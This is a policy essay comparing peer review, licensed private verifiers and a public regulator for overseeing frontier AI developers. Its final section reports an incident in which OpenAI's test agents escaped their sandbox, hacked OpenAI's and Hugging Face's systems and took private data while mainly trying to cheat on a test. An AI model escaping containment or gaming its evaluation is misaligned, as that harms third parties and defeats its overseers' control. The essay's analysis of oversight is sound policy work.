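Suppose a standard required developers to monitor how their own staff use an unreleased model. A FINRA-style examiner would confirm that the monitoring software was running and that someone had signed off each alert. A peer reviewer would instead sit with the people who handle the alerts, and might notice that they close 200 in a shift without opening most of them. The developer would have followed the rule even though its monitoring was nearly useless.

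Rules have advantages, though. Two examiners should reach the same verdict on a clear rule, so a body can fairly fine a developer for breaking it. A fine for mediocre management would be much harder to defend before an appeal court. INPO avoids this difficulty because it doesn't issue fines.

Thomas expects members of a FINRA-style body to favour strict enforcement because each wants its competitors watched closely. That motive might make examinations tougher, but it would undermine a peer review, which relies on the visiting engineer's judgement.

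Two of the proposals would bring reviewers inside the developer's organisation, which is closer to INPO's work than the model tests in Hassabis's essay are. Under Thomas's plan, examiners would audit how a developer works, from the choice of training data to the monitoring of released models, and would try to get problems fixed before punishing anyone. Nguyen and colleagues want a standards body to certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one day soon goes out of date.

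### Where SAFA could house peer review

Of SAFA's four reported tasks, turning pledges into standards offers the best starting point, because a peer-review programme needs written criteria and those standards could serve as a first draft. They would have to describe good work as well as minimum duties. A description of how a well-run developer chooses its tests and handles an alarming result would be far more useful to a reviewer than a rule such as "Test every model before release".

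Peer review fits less well under SAFA's auditing task, though the two look similar. SAFA intends to qualify independent auditors, and an engineer on loan from a competitor isn't independent in the usual sense. SAFA could address this by offering two qualifications, one for outside auditors who certify compliance and one for peer reviewers who advise the developer in confidence. Incident reports would help both groups decide where to look. Peer review would fit least well under SAFA's support for outside testing, which concerns the model more than the people who built it.

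Thomas's plan also has some useful features. Developers would lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. Each developer would also name a safety officer, and these officers would form a standing committee with direct access to the board. That committee could organise visits between companies. However, Thomas assigns audits to permanent enforcement staff and uses loaned staff only for drafting, so a peer-review programme would need its own mandate.

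Peer review under SAFA would probably also require separating reviewers from anyone with the power to punish, so that staff would still speak frankly. SAFA has no defined penalties, which is a serious weakness in a body modeled on FINRA but would make this separation easier to establish at the start.

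## Proposals for private verifiers licensed by government

Some proposals would have government license several private organisations to check AI developers, instead of leaving the checking to the industry or giving it to a government agency. Government would decide how safe AI has to be, and each developer would choose one of the organisations and pay for its work. American bills usually call these organisations "independent verification organizations". California enacted a mild version of this system in September 2026.

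### From regulatory markets to private governance

The idea goes back to Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments can't write detailed technical rules for AI fast enough, but that leaving the rules to industry standards bodies lets engineers decide questions that belong to voters. For example, an international standards document on bias in AI covers discrimination mainly through statistics. Elsewhere in the economy, courts and regulators who answer to the public decide what counts as discrimination.

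In a regulatory market, government sets only the outcome. This can be a number, such as how many fraudulent transactions a bank's AI approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve it. Government licenses them, audits their results and requires companies to hire one. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, stresses that this isn't self-regulation, because the companies don't set the outcomes.

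Competition among verifiers is meant to draw money and talent into inspecting AI. A verifier that invented a cheaper or more revealing test would win customers, and it could sell the same test in several countries if it had a licence in each. INPO has no competitor, so it has less reason to look for better methods.

Licensing private verifiers works better for frequent harms than for rare disasters. A government can count fraudulent transactions every month and withdraw the licence of a verifier whose customers have too many. Catastrophes are too rare for this, and a careless verifier might have a clean record for years. For the worst risks, officials would have to judge the verifiers' methods themselves, which is technical work they had meant to delegate.

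Hadfield and Clark would make companies hire a verifier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make participation voluntary and offer certified developers protection from lawsuits under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. The protection would cover harm that users cause by misusing a developer's models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, the victims could not sue the developer, but they could if the model escaped from a test and defrauded them by itself.

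Ball argues that phone and electricity companies are mostly not liable for their customers' crimes, and that AI will become just as basic to the economy. Without some protection from liability, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, one lawsuit at a time. Ball would also have verifiers oversee the whole company, including its research practices and internal processes, because developers change their models almost weekly. This would make the verifiers' work more like that of an INPO team.

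*Liability for misuse of models*, a summary of the plan on the forum LessWrong, lists the main safeguards. The verifier would audit each developer about once a year and could withdraw the developer's legal protection. Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers would lose that protection even if the verifier had not withdrawn it. The government would periodically renew verifiers' licences and could revoke the licence of any verifier that ignored violations. In *Putting private governance into action*, Ball adds that developers could leave the scheme at any time but would then lose their legal protection.

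Ball wrote the paper as a fellow of Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's bill, and now works at OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. OpenAI would gain from such protection.

### What the legislatures have done

California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's plan but lost most of it over successive versions. In April 2025, the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysis. The next version replaced immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The bill stalled that May. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to try again in California and elsewhere the following year. The bill returned in January 2026 without the presumption,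 as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* record show.

Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers, and developers don't have to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text of the law on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page. So a developer that pays for verification gets evidence and perhaps a better reputation. The Senate passed this weaker bill 39 to 0 in its final vote, compared with 31 to 7 in January, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

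A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. MLex (2026) expects the two laws to prepare the ground for compulsory audits.

Other legislatures have gone in different directions.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | The state designates qualified verifiers | No |
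| Ohio HB 628 | In a House committee at the end of May 2026 | The attorney general would license verifiers | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Public Act 26-100, May 2026 | A trial with up to five verifiers, ending in March 2031 | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 as a study | A commission was to report on the idea by 1 November 2026 | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted by August 2026 | Yearly outside audits, without a licence for auditors | Yes, for large frontier developers |
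| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress, June 2026 | A federal centre would license verifiers to check developers twice a year | Yes, for large frontier developers |

Virginia's bill would originally have licensed verifiers, according to VPAP's *HB797* page, but the version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* only orders a study of whether licensing is feasible. Connecticut's trial starts in October 2027, and officials must evaluate it by the end of 2028. They will have about 15 months of evidence, which is probably too little to learn much about rare harms.

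The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Illinois measure as enacted. Illinois and the federal draft are closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because large developers can't opt out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis describes both measures and explains why California had never managed to require AI audits. Business groups had objected that nobody had settled who was qualified to audit AI or what standards auditors should apply, and they called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent".

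### How a licence would work in Ohio

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* has the most detailed mechanism. An organisation that wants a licence would submit a plan to the attorney general, naming each risk it intends to check and defining an acceptable level of that risk. The plan would have to include measurable targets, the tests the organisation would use, and what it would do when a developer falls short. The attorney general could approve the plan for some risks and reject it for others. Applicants would also have to show that they are independent of the AI industry.

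The verifier would then apply its plan to any developer that asked. It would examine the developer's models and how the developer manages risk, trains its staff and protects whistleblowers. After certification, the developer would have to report new dangers, cooperate with monitoring and make the corrections the verifier prescribes. If it didn't, the verifier would have to withdraw the certificate.

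In return, Ohio courts would presume that the developer is not liable for injuries or property damage arising from a risk the verifier had checked. A hospital that lost its computer systems to an attack carried out with a verified model would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed misconduct, such as hiding a known weakness from the verifier, and that the misconduct had caused the damage. If the verifier's licence didn't cover cyberattacks, the hospital could sue as usual. The presumption is broader than the protection Ball wanted, because it isn't limited to misuse by customers.

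Connecticut offers developers much less legal protection. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a developer can use its verification as evidence in some private lawsuits, but never against the attorney general or a state agency.

LawAI, a legal research group, considers it risky to shield companies from liability while nobody knows how large the dangers are or which precautions work. An article in The Dispatch argues that voluntary verification depends on companies' fear of lawsuits, which would give lawmakers a reason to keep liability law burdensome for companies instead of improving it. The author also worries that officials would stop learning about AI once private firms did it for them. Connecticut's approach reduces the risk LawAI describes but gives developers little reason to join.

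Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete, or if a model it had verified caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent. The last ground should make verifiers careful, though it may also lead them to avoid the riskiest developers. If two verifiers served six frontier developers, revoking one licence could leave half the developers without certificates. The attorney general may give a verifier a chance to fix the problem first, and would probably be tempted to do so often.

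### How thorough the checks should be

A certificate is of little use unless people know how thoroughly the verifier checked. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and co-authors at the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) address this by defining four AI Assurance Levels. These range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking that should be reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

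The levels would let lawmakers match the legal benefit to the quality of the audit. None of the state measures does this. Without levels, a developer could buy the most superficial audit the licence allowed and receive the same protection as one that accepted continuous monitoring. AVERI's framework covers the developer's organisation as well as its models, and includes an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay for its own audit.

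In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage had earlier found much to like in Ball's proposal. The two approaches fit together fairly well because Ball deliberately leaves the choice of methods to competing verifiers.

### Licensed verifiers and industry-owned review

| | Licensed verifiers | Industry-owned review, as at INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the developer under review | All members, through their dues |
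| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer, from the licensed organisations | The institute |
| Expertise | Specialist auditors, in a profession that barely exists yet | Permanent staff and people who do the same work at other companies |
| Access | Set by the law, the licence and the contract | Broad access to the site, its records and its staff at work |
| After a bad finding | Corrections, then loss of the certificate and any legal benefit | Corrections, a poor grade and pressure from other chief executives |

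Verifiers have the advantage of not working for a competitor. Some of their findings can also become public, whereas INPO's reports stay inside the industry. Under the Ohio proposal, verifiers would report each year to the legislature and state officials, listing the models they had verified and summarising the results. A state advisory council would publish the reports with sensitive details removed.

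Keeping expertise current is a bigger problem for private verifiers. They can hire former employees of AI companies, but those employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly, whereas peer reviewers return to the same kind of work after a visit. Verifiers may also depend on developers for equipment. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack. A licence wouldn't remove this dependence unless someone other than the developer paid for the computing.

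### Whether developers would shop for lenient verifiers

The main objection to the scheme is that developers would choose whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy. California forbids verifiers from accepting fees that depend on the result, but a verifier that gives a developer a failing result may still lose that developer's business the following year.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment that tested a remedy. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules. Auditors for these plants were assigned at random and paid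 a fixed fee from a common pool. A second team remeasured a random sample of the pollution sources, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. Under the new rules, they were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old rules. The drop was fairly modest relative to the normal variation in pollution, but it came mostly from the worst polluters.

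The experiment is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors without other safeguards. It supports random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks as a package, because the treated plants received all three and the researchers could not cleanly separate their effects.

Some of these remedies would be easier to apply to AI verifiers than others. Back-checking would work for model tests, because CAISI or another laboratory could repeat a sample of them on the same version of the model. It would work less well for a review of how staff make decisions, because a second team can't observe the same decisions. Pooled payment is also practical, and Anthropic suggested it in its June 2026 policy framework as one way to keep evaluators independent. Random assignment would need several competent verifiers and probably a legal duty for developers to accept the one assigned.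 Audits were mandatory for Gujarat's plants, but a developer in a voluntary scheme could leave if it was assigned a strict verifier.

Random assignment would also weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on, because a verifier with better methods would no longer win more customers. Government could keep some of the incentive to improve methods by assigning more work to verifiers whose results held up in back-checks.

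Credit ratings show what can happen without such remedies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011) found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices, so the payment arrangement wasn't the only cause. Companies also pay for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up much better, probably in part because thousands of companies issue bonds and an agency can risk losing any one of them. Much of the mortgage business came from a small number of banks, and verifiers of frontier AI would have even fewer potential customers.

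An industry-owned institute avoids this kind of shopping because a member that dislikes its reviewers cannot switch to another institute. But the members could agree to soften the criteria for everyone.

### Combining the two

The two schemes could work together. Peers would review how a developer operates, and licensed verifiers would certify that its released models meet the required targets. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related division of work, in which government and industry set standards together and a market of auditors checks compliance.

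An institute run by the developers' chief executives probably could not be the verifier, because Ohio's licence requires independence from the AI industry and California's criteria include freedom from control by the company under assessment. The institute could still contribute to the standards, since California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. If SAFA carries out its plan to qualify auditors, developers would also benefit from its requirements matching the state's.

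Confidentiality would be harder to arrange. Under Ohio's bill, a developer would lose its legal protection if it failed to tell the verifier about a newly discovered risk and someone was hurt as a result. A developer whose peer reviewers found such a risk would have to report it to the verifier, so it might prefer reviewers who wrote little down. One solution would be to require disclosure of the risk but keep the interview notes, grades and names private. The verifier could also ask the institute to confirm that the developer had taken part in a review and finished its corrections, much as the nuclear industry's insurer relies on INPO rather than repeating its work.

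## The case for a public regulator, and the charge of capture

An auditor or a peer reviewer can tell a developer that a new model is too dangerous to release, but neither can stop the release if the developer disagrees. INPO had the same limitation at Peach Bottom, where only the NRC could order a shutdown. This limitation is the main reason for wanting a public regulator that can block a model. Companies that review one another are also competitors, and each may hesitate to demand a delay that it would resent itself.

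Companies also control much of what outsiders learn about them. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and others in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The signatories complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. They wanted government to set binding standards and require independent audits, and Congress to leave states free to go further.

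Even good access doesn't give a reviewer leverage. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), thinks outside testers can find flaws in a model but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. They also need agreed measurements, a way to report failures to people outside the company, and a rule that the company must fix what they find.

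### Amodei's aviation regulator

The best-known proposal for such a regulator comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He proposes a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers.

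Any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

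A government agency could run the tests itself, or it could authorise private organisations to run them, as Hadfield and Clark suggest. Amodei accepts either approach, so his plan overlaps with licensed verification. He differs from his rivals mainly over who makes the final decision, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei would give it to a federal agency from the start, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews by an industry-funded body. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum that would certify both companies and countries.

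Amodei previously asked for much less. In 2023 and 2024 he thought nobody knew enough about the dangers to write good rules, so Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He based this on the company's experience with its own safety policy, under which requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work while bigger risks went unnoticed. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity. His earlier worry is still a good reason to let a regulator revise its tests without waiting for Congress.

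In September Amodei also asked developers to give outside teams "employee-like access" so those teams could check whether a company follows its own safety practices. This is his closest idea to INPO, because the teams would see how people work as well as what the model can do.

### Objections to a voluntary start

Hassabis would also make testing compulsory eventually, but his essay doesn't give a date or say who would decide that the tests work. If the standards body decided, its funders would face new legal duties as soon as it approved the tests. This is why Yoshua Bengio, as Kahn reports, demands "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules.

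A roadmap could solve this by setting a deadline and a fallback in case the tests aren't ready. For example, starting in January 2028, developers might have to submit every frontier model for assessment with the best tests available at the time. A fixed date might mean using some poor tests, but it would give developers a reason to help improve them.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, is more critical of voluntary measures. After an OpenAI system hacked the AI company Hugging Face, dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, responded by announcing a voluntary safety alliance. Public Citizen then issued *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*. J.B. Branch, who directs its federal AI policy work, said the hack should end the "illusion" that such initiatives can replace government oversight. The group wants mandatory testing, independent audits,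 compulsory incident reports and regulators who can take dangerous systems off the market.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, draws the same lesson from social media. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argues that Congress failed there by letting technology companies regulate themselves. He likes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but wants a law to require them.

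### What a regulator could get wrong

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that approval would be slow and would put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not accept the same constraints. Delays could be expensive, since a developer may release several models a year. The point about China is weaker, because a rule for models sold in the United States would also cover Chinese companies that want American customers. But Kahn points out that such a rule would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

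Political interference looks like a more serious problem. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after about three months as head of CAISI, the government's testing office. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A regulator whose leaders changed often would struggle to keep good engineers, and developers might suspect that its verdicts depended on political favour.

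But officials can interfere even without a statute. In his order of 2 June, the president disclaimed any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing in practice. A law could at least specify the grounds for blocking a model and give the developer a right of appeal.

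Public agencies can also become too close to the companies they oversee. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Anyone modeling an AI regulator on the FAA would have to decide how much testing to leave to the developers.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

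| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised in November | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
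| What government could do | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards | Refuse the approval that a model needs before release | Set safety standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, with evaluators testing a model before its developer used it internally as well as before release. Some of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were still testing their systems, when a check at release would have come too late. CAISI could also require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended things their models did to third parties.

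It would also be slow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan and four others. A section-by-section summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the verifiers and have 180 days to write the main rules. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised bill, so SAFE is the only one of the three with support from both parties. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

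None of these plans assigns a role to peer review by rival companies. If any of the plans passed, though, the Commerce Department could do for a peer-review institute what the NRC does for INPO.

### Leniency and FINRA's record

Capture means an overseer bends its rules or judgments to suit the firms it oversees. The critics Axios mentions fear rules so expensive that only the largest AI companies could comply. An overseer can also be too lenient with its own members, which is the more immediate danger when competitors review each other.

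Critics accuse FINRA of such leniency, and they complain about more than low fines. According to Kahn, Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly said that FINRA favours the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect, and whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms.

The most specific evidence concerns a "restricted" label that FINRA can give high-risk firms to warn investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year. Using public records of upheld complaints, regulatory trouble and links to expelled firms, SLCG identified at least 13 brokerages that deserved the label. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, and FINRA may have had information that the public records lacked, but its failure to label any firm is still hard to defend.

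FINRA addresses the conflict of interest with a board that has more public than industry governors, so the brokerages can't vote down a strict rule or an aggressive budget on their own. But FINRA already had that majority when it failed to use the label, so public governors are evidently not enough. They don't conduct examinations, and they learn about most firms from the staff.

Reviewers at a peer-review institute would probably start being lenient during the site visit. Suppose an engineer from one developer finds that a competitor ignored a worrying test result. The engineer knows that the competitor's staff will review the engineer's own company next year, and so may describe the problem as a communication issue. The board would see a mild report and have no reason to question it. Public governors could help more if they were able to read the reviewers' working notes and send a second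 team when a report looked too lenient.

### How self-regulation can keep a law away

An industry body might do its work well and still leave the public worse off if legislators decided its existence made a law unnecessary. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett formalized this charge of forestalling in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000).

In their model, companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If it does, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be. Companies can prevent the campaign by restraining themselves just enough that the public would gain less from a law than it would spend campaigning for one.

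As a simplified example, suppose a campaign would cost $30 million and would certainly win a law worth $100 million to the public, a net gain of $70 million. If the companies voluntarily provide safety worth $71 million, a law would add only $29 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up $1 million better off than if it had campaigned for the law, and the companies avoid both the stricter law and the cost of lobbying against it.

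Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which everyone gains from such an outcome. They also found that firms in the United States cut toxic chemical releases more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

The public loses if it overestimates what the companies are doing. If their measures seemed to be worth $71 million but were really worth $40 million, nobody would campaign and the public would be $30 million worse off. Confidential peer reviews make this mistake more likely, because outsiders can't see what the reviewers found.

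Companies can also make campaigning more expensive. If the campaign in the example cost $60 million, they would need to provide only about $41 million worth of safety to prevent it. They can also drop a voluntary measure once the campaigners have disbanded, whereas they would need Congress to repeal a law. But if no law has any chance of passing, even a weak voluntary measure is an improvement.

### What AI companies have asked for

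The events of September 2026 look a lot like the model. Pressure for regulation rose after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI. On 29 September, leading executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. But the accord may have made little difference to the bills. Trump had already called the safety warnings a "hoax", and the companies had their own reasons to be alarmed by AI agents that broke into outside systems.

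OpenAI's record is mixed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the company once openly supported licensing for powerful models. It then opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 plan could not block a release. In September, however, OpenAI backed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and this was reported the same day the company confirmed its work on SAFA. OpenAI would have little reason to back the Act if it wanted SAFA only as a way to avoid legislation.

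Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was also among the original funders of Leading the Future, a political action committee that started with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation. In the model, this is spending meant to make a law harder to pass. The effort hasn't worked very well. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the committee received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups that favour AI safety became a major source of campaign money.

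Anthropic has supported more binding laws than its main rivals, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047. In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson said it represented the policies Anthropic had advocated since June, but the draft was much weaker than Amodei's essay suggested.

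Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

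Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of releasing one. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they would probably compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part that overrides state laws.

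The fear of forestalling is strongest where a federal proposal would cancel state laws (pre-emption). The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, paired new duties for developers with a three-year limit on state rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the limit on state rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also override state laws while letting the federal government block models.

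None of these proposals offers pre-emption in return for joining an industry body. The September reports on SAFA mention neither such a bargain nor any legal protection for members. Ohio's bill would offer legal protection in return for certification, but a state-licensed verifier would have to issue the certificate. If a future bill treated SAFA membership as proof of reasonable care, that would be a much clearer sign of an attempt to forestall regulation than anything on the record so far.

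### From voluntary standards to law

Defenders of voluntary bodies reply that legislators need existing practices to write into law. AI developers had begun publishing safety policies before any American law required it. After the fight over SB 1047, bills in California, New York and Michigan would have made such policies compulsory for major developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The policies would have to explain how the company assesses and reduces risks and protects its models. Because companies had already written such policies, it was harder to call the requirement unworkable.

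This is good evidence that voluntary practice can lead to law, but the bills adopted only part of that practice. They required developers to publish a policy but let them decide most of its contents. An institute that wrote detailed review criteria could give lawmakers more detail to draw on, especially if it published the criteria and kept only the findings confidential.

*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*, a 2026 commentary from Brookings, suggests accepting the industry's help if government and civil society take part in writing the standards and if somebody enforces them. It cites as precedents the international rules against money laundering and the Basel III rules on bank capital, which countries and national regulators backed with consequences for ignoring them. Both sets of rules came from bodies run by governments or central banks, so they are better evidence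 for enforcement than for industry leadership. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors.

SAFA's plan to qualify auditors may soon have a practical use. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which first met in October, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Official recognition of SAFA's list of auditors would give a voluntary standard some force within weeks.

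SAFA's founders could answer much of the suspicion about their motives by supporting a bill that let the Commerce Department adopt SAFA's standards, make them stricter and enforce them against the founders. Anthropic's leaked draft would have blocked this, because it did not let the department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The revised FRONTIER Act also lacks binding safety standards.

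## Whether AI developers share one another's fate without a founding accident

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, explains why American utilities pay for inspections of plants they don't own. The argument has four premises:

- An accident at one operator harms all of them.
- The operators know this.
- Each can see how the others run their plants and put pressure on the careless ones.
- Each is therefore willing to pay for the others' safety.

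The image in the title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". AI developers fit some of these premises much better than others.

### Whether one developer's accident harms the rest

The best measurements of shared fate come from the American chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. An average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their market value before Bhopal, and about 1.1 per cent in the five years afterwards. The loss became negligible after the industry set up a joint programme, Responsible Care.

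A disaster therefore makes companies notice that they depend on each other and also makes them more dependent, because investors and the public start to treat every later accident as evidence about the whole industry. AI developers that have never been through a disaster may be right to think that a small accident at a rival would do them little harm.

Damage to one company's reputation spreads most easily to others when outsiders can't tell the companies apart. Trout thinks consumers can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well, partly because public tests show how often each model makes things up. A faulty chatbot should mostly hurt the company that sells it. But hardly anyone outside a developer knows whether it has taken the right precautions against rare catastrophes. In the extreme case, Trout writes, the whole industry could collapse after such a catastrophe and consumers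 could lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

Officials have already extended restrictions from one AI developer to another. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because its capabilities resembled those of the Anthropic models they had restricted in June 2026. The officials were responding to what the models could do rather than to an accident.

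### The Hugging Face incident

An accident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. The AI agents were supposed to stay off the internet, but they reached it and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

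Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity three days later, linked it to the attack on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day. The agents had obtained some private data, but the immediate consequences were limited. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

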